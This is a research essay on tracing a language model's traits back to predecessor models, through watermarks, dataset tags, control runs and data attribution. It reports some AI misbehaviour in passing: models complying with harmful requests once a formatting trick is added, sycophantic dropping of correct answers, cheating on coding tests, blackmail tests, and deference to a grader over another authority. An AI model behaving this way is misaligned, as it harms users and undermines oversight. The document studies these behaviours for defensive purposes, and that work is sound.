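Used alone, this method, Gumbel-max, gives the same answer every time someone repeats a prompt, and it can make a model get stuck repeating itself. TextSeal therefore switches at random between two keys, using the second for 10% of tokens by default. The detector computes a score under each key and combines the two scores, giving more weight to positions where more than one next token was plausible.

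Annotators showed almost no overall preference between marked and unmarked answers. They rated 79% of 6,000 pairs as ties, and preferred the marked answer in 643 pairs and the unmarked one in 620. Average accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 70.6% both with and without the mark at one temperature, and 69.1% with it and 69.3% without it at a higher one. However, marking reduces the variety among repeated answers to the same prompt. Sander, Chang and colleagues say that this may affect work that relies on choosing among several outputs. Training pipelines often do this, both when a judge picks between drafts and when RL compares rollouts for one prompt.

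To test for radioactivity, they had a 14-billion-parameter teacher write solutions to maths problems and fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student on about 2,400 that passed their filters. They report a p-value for TextSeal of about 10⁻³⁶ in their main results and 10⁻¹¹⁰ in a comparison of scoring rules, both far too small to put down to chance. The student scored 79.9% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 75.5% for a student of the unmarked teacher and 64.5% before fine-tuning, so the mark didn't prevent it from learning. The conditions made detection easy, though, because every solution carried the mark and the testers had all of them. They also tested the students straight after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how well the mark survives later training.

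The same experiment tested SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in Gemini, and detected it in the student with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴. Anthropic says Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Its announcement is about checking text and doesn't mention testing whether another model trained on Claude's output. The TextSeal experiment suggests such a test would be possible, at least for a student that learned mostly from Claude, but only someone with Anthropic's key could run it properly.

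Another way to improve on the green list is to make the mark easier for a student to learn. The ordinary green list gives every green token the same bonus, even those the student would rarely use. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, concentrate the bonus on tokens the student is likely to learn. They don't know which student will train on the text, so they use a small *proxy* model in its place. If the proxy assigns probability *q* to a token and total probability *L* to the green tokens, the token's bonus is proportional to *q*(1 − *L*) if it is green and −*qL* if it is red.

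Suppose the proxy gives "begin" (green) a probability of 0.6, "start" (red) 0.3 and "commence" (green) 0.1, so that *L* is 0.7. The bonuses are then proportional to 0.18, −0.21 and 0.03. Each number is the rate at which the proxy's total green probability would change if that token's score rose slightly. The watermark therefore favours the tokens that would most increase a student's green probability, assuming for simplicity that training affects all the scores in a similar way.

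When the two kinds of watermark left the teacher equally accurate on school maths problems, the new one gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary green list 0.09. These figures look weak beside the others partly because Xu and colleagues use a cautious formula, exp(−2*T*(*G*/*T* − *g*)²). For the 2,700 green tokens in the example above, it gives 0.0003 instead of 0.000002. They also compared 100 marked students with 100 unmarked ones in the hardest setting, where the tester sees only text, lacks the training data and uses a proxy from a different model family. With a threshold strict enough to avoid any false alarms, they detected 55% of the marked students with the new watermark and 24% with the green list.

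The stronger mark made the teacher's answers much worse. The teacher solved 67% of the problems in that test, compared with about 80% under a milder version of the mark. Xu and colleagues envisage applying the mark only to requests that look like an attempt to copy the model. A developer would be unlikely to want to train its own successor on answers that much worse. It would also have less need for the stronger mark, because it would have the exact training text, and the advantage over the green list mostly disappeared when the tester had that text, unless the proxy and the student were the same model. The experiments end after one round of fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the stronger mark lasts longer.

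### Marking a student through scores alone

A text watermark can't trace a predecessor that wrote no text, such as a judge that only gives scores. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead hide a pattern in the scores. The student writes every response itself, and the judge returns only a number from 0 to 100.

The judge's owner chooses a few features that have two acceptable forms. Some are superficial, such as single or double quotation marks in code, or "Therefore" or "So" at the start of the last paragraph. Others are ways of solving a problem, such as doing geometry with or without coordinates. The owner registers a secret code specifying the preferred form of each feature. When a response would otherwise score at least 60 and clearly shows one of the two forms, the judge adds 5 points for the preferred form and subtracts 5 for the other. Two responses whose quality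 differs by more than 10 points therefore keep their order.

A few points can have a large effect because the students trained with GRPO, which divides each response's distance from its group's average score by how much the group's scores vary. If every response in a group would score 80 without the hidden bonus, only the bonus makes their scores differ, and GRPO scales that small difference up into a full-sized reward for writing "Therefore".

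Li and colleagues tested eight students trained with marked scores, four in each of two settings. They couldn't calculate a false alarm rate from a random key, as one can with text watermarks, because an ordinary model may use the word "Therefore" often. Instead they trained 100 comparison students per setting, half with ordinary scores and half with a decoy pattern. All eight marked students matched the code more closely than every comparison student in their setting. None of 40 other unmarked students, from other model families, crossed the threshold. The separation was wide, but with 100 comparison students the p-value can't go below 1/101, which would not be significant after correcting for tests of many keys.

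The number of codes is also limited. Four features allow 16 codes, but Li and colleagues require any two registered codes to differ in at least two places, which leaves at most eight. A company with more than eight judge versions would need more features. Li and colleagues also rescored the marked students under other codes, and the average score fell to zero when two of the four preferences changed. The scoring formula guarantees this, so the result is less informative than it seems.

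The mark had little effect on ability and survived further training. In the tests of a single feature, marked students scored between 0.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than students trained with ordinary scores. In one Llama student, the marked preference raised the use of the chosen closing word by 44 and 65 percentage points on two maths tests, and the gaps were still 39 and 58 points after 1,024 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning. In a larger student marked through its problem-solving strategies, the effect fell only from 15.4 to 15.2 points. Strategies may last longer because ordinary fine-tuning puts little pressure on them but constantly exposes the student to new wording. This is the most thorough evidence that any of these marks survives further training, but the training runs tested were fairly short.

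### Training a model to name its sources

A watermark test needs a key and thousands of tokens. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, propose that developers train the model to report the source of an answer itself. They give each dataset its own tag, a new token added to the vocabulary, and use each training example in two ways. In the ordinary version, the model sees a prompt and learns to produce the answer. In the debug version, a special trigger token comes before the prompt, and the model learns to produce the answer followed by the tag of the dataset it came from. Training minimises the sum

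*L* = *L*_standard + *β* *L*_debug

where each term measures how badly the model predicts its target, and *β* sets how much the debug version counts. Users who don't type the trigger see normal answers. A developer who does gets an answer with a tag at the end. The method depends on good records, since somebody has to know the source of every example before training starts.

Mo and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, covering invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous science. On new questions of the same kinds, the models gave the right tag about 96% of the time on average. A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier, which read only the finished answer, was right about 98% of the time.

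The classifier's success makes it doubtful that the tag identifies the dataset that caused a reply. The classifier has no information about the model's internals or how the model learned anything. It gets the right answer because a reply about chest pain resembles the medical dataset. DebugLM may be choosing its tags the same way, in which case a tag for dataset 2 means only that the reply resembles that dataset, not that the model learned it there.

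In reply, Mo and colleagues turned the questions from two of the datasets into multiple choice and told the model to answer with a single letter. The accuracy of methods that compare the answer with the training data fell sharply, in some cases to nearly 0%, while DebugLM's stayed high. This shows that the tag doesn't depend on the style of the answer. But the competing methods had only a letter to work with, whereas DebugLM also had the question, which can still be recognizably medical when the answer is "B". A classifier given both the question and the answer would be a fairer comparison. In another test, DebugLM gave the right tag for every question in a newly written set about the invented authors. That rules out simple phrase matching, but DebugLM could still have been recognizing the subject.

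A more informative test would use a trait that several datasets share, or one that doesn't resemble the data it came from. If Cedar had tags for Alder's and Birch's answers, an apology in reply to one of Birch's kinds of question would probably get Birch's tag, even though Alder's choices caused the habit of apologizing. A preference for owls learned from lists of numbers would be even harder to tag correctly, because a statement about owls doesn't resemble any of the lists.

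DebugLM may also make a model less capable. On MMLU, one of the two models scored 52.1%, compared with 58.6% for its base model, and the other scored 68.7%, compared with 70.1%. The base models hadn't trained on the five datasets, so some of the loss may come from the datasets rather than the tags. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't add the tags to a finished model, and that they don't know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. The method did work with 199 tags for the invented authors, which may be enough for a developer who wants one tag per predecessor version.

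### What a detected mark leaves open

Detecting a mark in a successor shows that it was trained on marked data, but not that the data caused a particular trait. The strength of the signal doesn't measure the data's influence either. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues trained students on identical marked data at two learning rates, one ten times the other, and got p-values of about 10⁻⁵⁸ and 10⁻³². The p-values differed because one student had fitted the data more closely than the other.

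Failing to detect a mark is weaker evidence than detecting one. The marked text may have been too short, too factual or too small a share of the data, or later training may have weakened the mark. Anthropic warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing and translation can make its mark undetectable, and these are common steps in preparing training data. People can also deliberately weaken or imitate marks, so a mark is more reliable for checking a developer's own pipeline than for proving that somebody else used the data.

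Marking also changes the data it is meant to trace. A radioactive watermark works because student models pick up statistical habits that no reader would notice, and subliminal traits spread in much the same way. No one has shown that an ordinary text watermark causes a troublesome trait, but marking only one of two training sets adds another difference between them. If a company replaces Alder's marked answers with unmarked answers from another model and Cedar's behaviour changes, the company can't tell whether the change came from the new author or the missing mark. It should mark both sets in the same way or leave both unmarked.

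## The case for control runs trained without the predecessor's data

A log can show that Alder wrote most of the apologies in Cedar's training data, and a watermark can show that Cedar trained on Alder's text. Neither shows how often Cedar would have apologised if Alder had contributed nothing. The only way to observe that is to train a version of Cedar without Alder's data.

Training data attribution estimates how data affects a model using less compute than retraining, but researchers check the estimates by retraining. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), one standard test is whether a method predicts the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data. Language models often don't behave as the estimates predict. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which estimated influence only weakly matched what happened when researchers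 removed or reweighted the data.

### The removal effect

*From Behavior to Provenance* gives a precise definition of what a control run measures. Let *D* be the full training data, *S* the part to withhold and *B* the measured rate of the trait. The random seed *ξ* fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. The removal effect is

*τ*(*S*) = average over *ξ* of [*B*(*D*, *ξ*) − *B*(*D* without *S*, *ξ*)]

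Suppose the company wants to know whether Birch's answers make Cedar refuse harmless requests. It trains Cedar with three seeds and gets refusal rates of 4, 7 and 10%. Without Birch's answers, the same seeds give 2, 6 and 7%. The differences are 2, 1 and 3 points, which average to a removal effect of 2 points. If the company had trained only one model of each kind, with different seeds, it might have compared 10% with 2% and attributed 8 points to Birch's answers, or compared 4% with 7% and concluded that Birch's answers prevented refusals.

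The two runs also need the same number of updates. *LoRIF* (2026), which describes an attribution method, points out that a run with less data makes fewer updates in the same number of passes. With 10,000 answers in batches of 10, one pass takes 1,000 updates. Without Alder's 6,000 answers it takes 400, and a trait might be weaker in the control because the control trained less. Giving the control more passes solves this, but then it sees each remaining answer two and a half times as often. When so much of the data comes from Alder, a replacement run may be the fairer comparison.

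Measuring the effect of single items this way takes a great many runs. *LoRIF* tested 50 training examples by removing each one in turn, with 50 seeds, for a total of 2,550 runs including those on the full data. This was feasible because the model had only 124 million parameters and trained on 1,024 short passages. Removing an example shrank its batch from eight to seven and left every later batch unchanged. The better of two attribution methods gave a ranking of the examples that had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the shortfall may be measurement noise, but an estimate this loose can't replace a control run when a developer needs to know what one contribution did.

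### What to withhold

The most direct control run leaves out everything one predecessor contributed. If that predecessor wrote answers, judged drafts and wrote a sampling script, the developer has to remove all three and needs good records to find them. A narrower control leaves out a single reward. For example, to test the reward for a playful personality that led to OpenAI's goblins, a developer would repeat the RL stage with every reward except that one. A broader control skips a whole stage of training.

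The developer should also train a second control without the same amount of randomly chosen data, because removing any 6,000 answers from Cedar's data will change Cedar somewhat. If Cedar's apology rate falls from 20% to 12% without the answers from its predecessor, Alder, and to 13% without a random 6,000, then Alder's answers mattered little more than other answers did.

A control run tests one particular batch of data, and the same predecessor might have produced a batch with a different effect. To address this, *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) built its data five times, each time with a newly trained teacher and an exactly matched control, and used three training seeds for each. The students outscored their controls in all 15 pairs, by an average of 4.80 percentage points. The company could do something similar by having Alder answer the prompts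 again. If Cedar's habit returned with each new set of answers, the company could attribute it to Alder rather than to an unlucky batch.

Developers can avoid repeating all of training for each control by saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model partway through training, and starting two branches from it that differ in only one respect. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained one language model from scratch and then applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning (RL), or SFT followed by RL to checkpoints from its pretraining. They ran pretraining only once and could compare the three kinds of later training at several points.

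Some developers already run small experiments of this kind to choose their data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a separate smaller model for each new source under consideration, on a mixture of half established data and half the new source. The developers were looking for effects on capabilities and for bad data that made training unstable. They could also test these models for traits such as blackmail or excessive apology, which would give them an early warning about each source and require little work beyond the tests. However, a small model's results may not hold for a large one.

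### Why reinforcement learning needs a branch

In SFT, the training data is a fixed list, so deleting one answer leaves the others unchanged. But in RL, the model writes its own training data. If the company withdraws a reward at step 1,000, the next update is different, so the model writes different rollouts at step 1,001. Those rollouts earn different scores, and the run moves further from the original. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a circular dependency between the data and the model.

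The company could remove the reward in two ways. It could subtract the reward from the scores of the rollouts logged in the original run and train on them again, which is called *replay*. Or it could go back to a checkpoint saved before the reward was introduced and have the model write new rollouts without it. The two methods can give very different results. Late in a run that rewarded playfulness, many of the logged rollouts might mention goblins, because the reward had already changed the model that wrote them. Some of those rollouts would score well for other reasons, so replaying them could teach a control to talk about goblins even with the reward removed. A model trained from the earlier checkpoint might never start talking about them.

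Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves that replay cannot in general replace branching. Even an analyst who knows how likely the original model was to produce every possible log, and how the altered model would turn out after training on any of them, can't calculate the effect of the change without knowing which logs the altered model would tend to produce. Rege also shows that in a simple problem, where a learner chooses twice between two options, the two methods can give effects with opposite signs, so that replay makes an experience look harmful when it actually improved the final model.

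Replay is more accurate when each update is small. Rege proves that the error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that the model never becomes nearly certain of its choices. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that the error can be small in practice. They estimated the influence of training samples in two simulated robot tasks, with and without a term for changes in later data, and compared both estimates with the results of retraining with new rollouts. The correlations were 0.192 with the term and 0.191 without it in one task, and 0.218 for both in the other.

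This is weak evidence against branching, however. The retraining covered only two rounds, so changes in the data had little time to build up, and correlations of about 0.2 mean that both estimates accounted for little of what happened. Withdrawing a reward for a whole run is also a much larger change than removing a few samples.

A branch also has to run for long enough. Hu and colleagues removed records that looked harmful and retrained a single round from the saved model, which is a branch on a very small scale. This improved training, but in a simulated moon-landing task, Liu and colleagues found samples that looked harmful after a short time and proved beneficial later. A developer who branches to test a reward should therefore continue both branches to the end of the stage. This requires saving the optimiser's internal state (the running averages it uses to set the size of each update)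 as well as the model's weights.

### An experiment on data with known origins

The most complete test of records, attribution and control runs together is *From Behavior to Provenance*, in which Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues trained a small model to predict values in tables. They used 5,000 artificial prediction tasks and recorded how a program generated each one, including whether it added missing values, hidden common causes, or *shortcuts*, which are misleading correlations that a model can exploit. An origin in this study is therefore a feature of the generating program, whereas the origins in Cedar's data are different AI models.

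After training, the researchers measured the model's ROC-AUC on 22 real datasets. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They then used four attribution methods to rank the 5,000 tasks by how much each had helped, removed the tasks at the top of a ranking, and retrained from scratch with the same number of updates.

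The best method for this purpose was Influence, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how its performance would change if a task counted for slightly less. Removing the 250 top-ranked tasks (5%) lowered the average ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing 250 random tasks lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 across four random removals, and removing the 250 bottom-ranked tasks raised it by 0.003. Removing the top-ranked 10% lowered it by 0.012, compared with 0.004 for a random 10%.

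They also tested whether the methods could find tasks with a particular origin. They made the real datasets misleading by adding shortcuts, used each method to rank the training tasks by how much they had affected the model's performance on those datasets, and counted how many of the top 5% came from the part of the program that creates shortcuts. Such tasks were 1.81 times as common in the top 5% as in the whole collection for TracIn, which adds up how well each task's gradient agrees with the target's at several checkpoints, and 1.60 times as common for Influence.

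TracIn was better at picking out the matching labels but worse at predicting the effect of removal. Using only tasks with shortcuts, the researchers compared removing the top-ranked ones with removing the same number at random. The difference in ROC-AUC was 0.030 for Influence and 0.023 for TracIn. A method can find many tasks of the right kind without finding the ones the model learned most from, since some tasks may repeat what others teach. Similarly, a method that reliably picked out Alder's answers in Cedar's data might still miss the answers that gave Cedar its habit.

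The distinction between label and effect is sound, but the numbers behind it are small. Influence and TracIn differ by only 0.007. For Influence, the abstract reports 0.043 for targeted removal and 0.016 for random removal, a difference of 0.027 rather than 0.030. The main result is also less certain than it looks, because four random removals give only a rough idea of how much results vary. If the 0.013 had come from a fifth random removal, a value that far above the other four would occur about one time in 20. The small gain from removing the bottom-ranked tasks makes chance a less likely explanation.

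It is also unclear how far this applies to language models. The model was tiny, and a loss of accuracy on tables is a different kind of change from a new verbal habit. Bouadi and colleagues acknowledge that the effects might differ in larger models and that they depend on the training procedure, so another optimiser or a longer run could change them.

Another result favours controls that withhold whole sources. When the researchers repeated the attribution with different seeds and checkpoints, Influence's rankings of individual tasks had an average correlation of 0.85. Summing the scores by source raised the correlation to 0.91 and also made the other three methods more consistent. Two runs may learn the same thing from different examples, so attribution to a source can be more consistent than attribution to a single example.

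### Gemini without its later training

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) used a much larger control, leaving out RL and any other stages that normally follow SFT. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, fine-tuned them on Gemini's SFT data, and compared them with the production models.

The researchers tested how the models handled ethical dilemmas, whether the models recognised that they were being tested, how often they refused harmless requests or complied with harmful ones, and how often they cheated in any way on a programming task. Automatic raters also checked the models' reasoning and answers on 50,000 real user prompts. The SFT-only and production models were "remarkably similar" across these tests. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the later stages to matter more.

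If a version of Gemini without RL shows a trait as often as the production version, the production model's own RL was not needed to create it, and an investigator can look first at pretraining and SFT. The investigator could not have learned this from even complete records of the SFT data, because RL might have strengthened or removed whatever the model learned from that data.

The title attributes more to SFT than the experiment supports. Both models in each comparison had the same pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT. The post attributes the traits to the combination, and a reader asked in the comments how the models had scored before SFT. Another asked whether the SFT data and settings were exactly those used for the production models. If they weren't, the two models differed in more than the later stages. The error bars cover uncertainty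 in the tests but not how much the scores would vary between repeated training runs.

RL may also have shaped these traits indirectly. If an earlier Gemini model acquired a habit through RL and then wrote SFT answers for a later one, the later model could pick up the habit without any RL of its own. Google DeepMind similarly notes in its follow-up work that once a teacher has a behaviour, for instance because of RL, passing it on becomes easier. An SFT-only control would still have the habit, since it trains on the same answers. To find the source, a developer would have to withhold or replace the earlier model's answers.

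The result also doesn't mean that RL has little effect on safety in general. A third reader suggested that Gemini's safety RL might be weak, or that the tests missed the traits it affects. Google DeepMind doesn't extend its conclusion to other model families or to future versions of Gemini, and research on another model found the opposite for at least one trait. OpenAI took several checkpoints from an RL run of its o3 model and trained two copies of each. It trained one copy on documents in which the grader preferred a certain coding style and another authority opposed it, and the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference between the copies showed how far the model followed the grader's preferences over the other authority's, and this tendency grew as RL went on. Besides using a different model, the o3 run differed from Gemini's in that it included no safety training.

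### Running the control before anyone complains

A company can train a control when it trains the successor, or wait until somebody reports a problem. If it waits, it will have a specific suspicion to test. Suppose users complain that Cedar denies that it is 2026, and the records show that Alder wrote most of the training answers that mention dates. The company can retrain without those answers and measure that one trait.

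A control that already exists can reveal traits nobody thought to look for. The company could give Cedar and an Alder-free version of Cedar the same wide range of prompts and look for any consistent difference. Without the control, the company might never investigate a trait that seems normal, because it would have no example of Cedar without that trait.

An OpenAI experiment shows how a control can change the interpretation of a result. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) had reported that documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems could make a model behave similarly, and that later training weakened this effect but did not remove it. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the idea in a model about the size of o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behaved well, and another trained on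 the same number in which they behaved badly. A third version, the control, skipped this stage. All three then went through the same SFT and RL, with no safety training.

On most tests of conversation, the first two versions scored about the same. Both scored at least as well as the version that skipped the stage, and clearly better on a test of concern for human wellbeing and on a blackmail scenario. Someone who had trained only the first two would probably have concluded that the documents made no difference. Even the stories about misbehaving AI systems seemed to have improved the model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model.

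The third version had also trained on about 340 million fewer tokens, so extra training of any kind might explain some of the difference. A fourth version trained on unrelated documents would have tested this, just as a targeted removal of data should be compared with a random one. Each version was trained only once, so some of the differences may also be due to chance. In tests where the models acted as agents, the average scores of the three versions didn't differ significantly.

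Searching for unexpected differences produces false alarms, just as testing many watermark keys does. With 200 traits and a 5% significance threshold, about ten will appear to differ even if Alder's contribution had no effect. Each difference found this way is a suspicion that needs testing with new seeds. A control run after a complaint is less prone to false alarms because it tests a single trait chosen in advance.

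When a company trains the successor, it still has the software, data and outside models it needs to train a control with an identical recipe. A year later, a provider may have withdrawn a model that the pipeline used to score rollouts. If the company trains the control at the start and keeps it, it can later investigate traits that nobody had heard of at the time by running only new tests.

But the company has to decide what to withhold before it knows what will go wrong. With five predecessors, there are 31 groups it could leave out, and it can afford to train very few of those controls. If it keeps a version of Cedar trained without Alder's data and the problem comes from Birch, both models may show the trait and the comparison won't identify the source. The best predecessors to leave out of an early control are those that contributed a large share of the data and have the same base model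 as the successor, since hidden traits pass most easily between such models.

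## The case for investigating only when a problem appears

A developer can release the successor without first training control models, keep whatever files the training left behind, and investigate only when somebody notices a problem.

The main argument for waiting is that few traits ever need explaining. A successor differs from its predecessors in many small ways, such as how often it uses semicolons, and nobody will ask where most of them came from. Developers already test for many of the dangerous ones before release, and they can sometimes correct a bad result without knowing its source. If an early control costs as much as the run it checks, and one successor in ten develops a trait worth tracing, a company that waits saves the cost of nine runs for every ten successors. The control it does run is also more useful, because it tests a specific suspicion. By then the company may also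 have methods that did not exist when it trained the successor.

For this to work, the evidence has to survive until someone needs it, and investigators need methods that can find a cause in it.

### How OpenAI found the source of the goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, and OpenAI found its first real lead only with GPT-5.4, a few months later, when mentions of the creatures increased again.

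The lead came from usage data. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so the word was almost 80 times as common per response as it was in other responses. If the model had just learned the habit from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

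OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the reward scores of RL training rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with those of rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the rollouts that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined.

That explained the goblins in Nerdy answers but not those in ordinary ones, since OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. So it measured how often the words appeared as training progressed, with and without the prompt. The two rates grew by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 30 to 90 per thousand answers, the rate without it might have gone from 1 to 3. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

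A search of the SFT data for the next model, GPT-5.5, then found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI attributes the tics to a feedback loop in which the reward made creatures more common in rollouts, some of those rollouts became SFT data, and training on that data made the model more likely to mention creatures.

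OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tried it in Codex immediately noticed it mentioning goblins. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

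### What made the search work and what it lacked

OpenAI could compare the rewards because it still had the text of the rollouts, knew which task each one answered, and could see how each reward had scored them. This strongly supports keeping RL records, and also shows that a developer with good records may not need a control run to find a likely cause.

Goblins were also easy to search for, because a rare word can be counted across millions of answers. Once OpenAI had found goblins, it could look for other creatures. If the trait had been a preference passed on through lists of numbers, as in the subliminal learning experiments, a search of the SFT data would have found nothing.

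OpenAI's post reports no run trained without the Nerdy reward, so the evidence for the cause is circumstantial. The parallel growth fits a habit that spread from the Nerdy training, but it would also fit a second cause that made creatures more common everywhere, such as another reward or SFT data that already contained them. The comparison of scores is also inconclusive, because answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways that the reward favoured. OpenAI could test this with little compute by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word in a few thousand rollouts and scoring them again, provided it kept the reward model. To learn how much the reward and the recycled SFT data each contributed to GPT-5.5's habit, OpenAI would have needed four runs: one with both, one with only the reward, one with only the recycled data, and one with neither.

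The repair doesn't establish the cause either, because OpenAI changed several things at once. If later models stop mentioning goblins, the filter on creature words alone might explain it. This hardly matters to a company that only wants to get rid of goblins, and OpenAI's ability to act on a probable cause is a fair point in favour of waiting. The delay was a more serious problem, because about four months passed between the first clear measurement and the retirement of the personality, and in that time the habit got into another model's training data. A harmful trait that was harder to notice might affect several generations of models before a developer caught it.

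### Tracing behaviour that has no keyword

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, is better evidence for waiting than the goblins, because the researchers traced a harmful behaviour that had no telltale word and confirmed the result by retraining. The open model Olmo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests after SFT. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. After DPO, the model often complied with those requests if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

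The researchers first collected 150 requests that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They fed both responses to the earlier checkpoint, recorded its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), and subtracted one set from the other. The average difference, called a *probe*, is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the change in behaviour. They then computed the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 training pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of that difference matched the probe.

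Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected labels on the top pairs reduced them by 78%, but also slightly reduced mathematical ability. The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing all the data written by the four worst of the 20 models that had generated it. Ranking the data cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model acting as judge, though the $30 excludes the cost of building the probe.

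That last step required a record of which model wrote each response. Ai2, which develops Olmo, also credits the success to its practice of publishing the individual preferred and rejected responses. The investigation started after the problem appeared, but it relied on checkpoints and records that most developers don't release and some may not keep.

Goodfire's work also weakens one argument for early controls, that a company without them may never notice an odd trait. A checkpoint saved just before a training stage can serve as the comparison model for that stage, so no extra model has to be trained. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* looked for side effects of about 260,000 preference pairs without specifying a behaviour in advance. According to Ai2, the process revealed that preference training had made Olmo more willing to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill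 the fish, which no one would have thought to test. However, such a comparison shows the combined effect of everything in the stage, so separating the contributions of two predecessors still takes further work.

Some traits are spread too thinly across the training data to be found by ranking examples. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. In Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Only 11 of some 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and the model never gave in. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that a probe had flagged made little difference.

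The cause was the pairing of authors. In half of the data, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. DPO trains a student to become more like the preferred author and less like the rejected one, and the student apparently picked up this difference along with the difference in quality. When Blank and colleagues trained on that half alone, the student gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they reversed the labels. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of authors, the ratio between the two authors' rates of giving in accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the students' rates.

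Blank and colleagues also worked after the fact. Example-level attribution had failed, but they succeeded with origin records and replacement runs. They couldn't repeat the calculation for the original data of Tülu 3, another open model, because nobody had specified which model wrote each response.

Investigators who start from a complaint may also disagree about where to look. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three model families on existing sycophancy benchmarks and found that pretraining and SFT had largely established the trait, and that preference training often added little or nothing. Both findings could be right, since the two studies measured different kinds of sycophancy in models with different preference data. In Blank and colleagues' own tests, the official Tülu model became slightly less sycophantic during DPO.

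### Estimating influence without retraining

Influence functions, the best-known form of training data attribution, estimate what would happen to a model's behaviour if one training item had been missing. Let *L*(*z*) be the model's loss (its prediction error) on a training item *z*, and *L*(*q*) its loss on a query *q*, such as an answer that mentions goblins. The influence of *z* on *q* is

*I*(*z*, *q*) = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

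The gradient ∇*L* lists how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. The Hessian, *H*, is a matrix describing how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. The product *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*) gives the direction in which the weights would shift if *z* counted for slightly less in training, and multiplying by ∇*L*(*q*) shows how much that shift would raise the loss on *q*. Dividing the result by *n*, the number of training items, estimates the effect of removing *z* altogether.

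A model with a single weight *w*, whose loss on a number *x* is ½(*w* − *x*)², shows what the formula approximates. If the model trains on 2, 4 and 9, the best weight is their average, 5. The gradient for the 9 is then 5 − 9 = −4 and *H* is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 will move the weight by −4/3, to about 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 actually gives 3. The estimate is wrong because the formula treats a full removal as a tiny change. This error shrinks as the data grows, and with 1,000 numbers the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

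Language models don't meet the assumptions behind this example. The formula requires training to have reached a minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction, but developers usually stop earlier. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights would also have 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attributed this to the approximations, incomplete training and the more basic problem that a change in weights needn't produce a matching change in behaviour.

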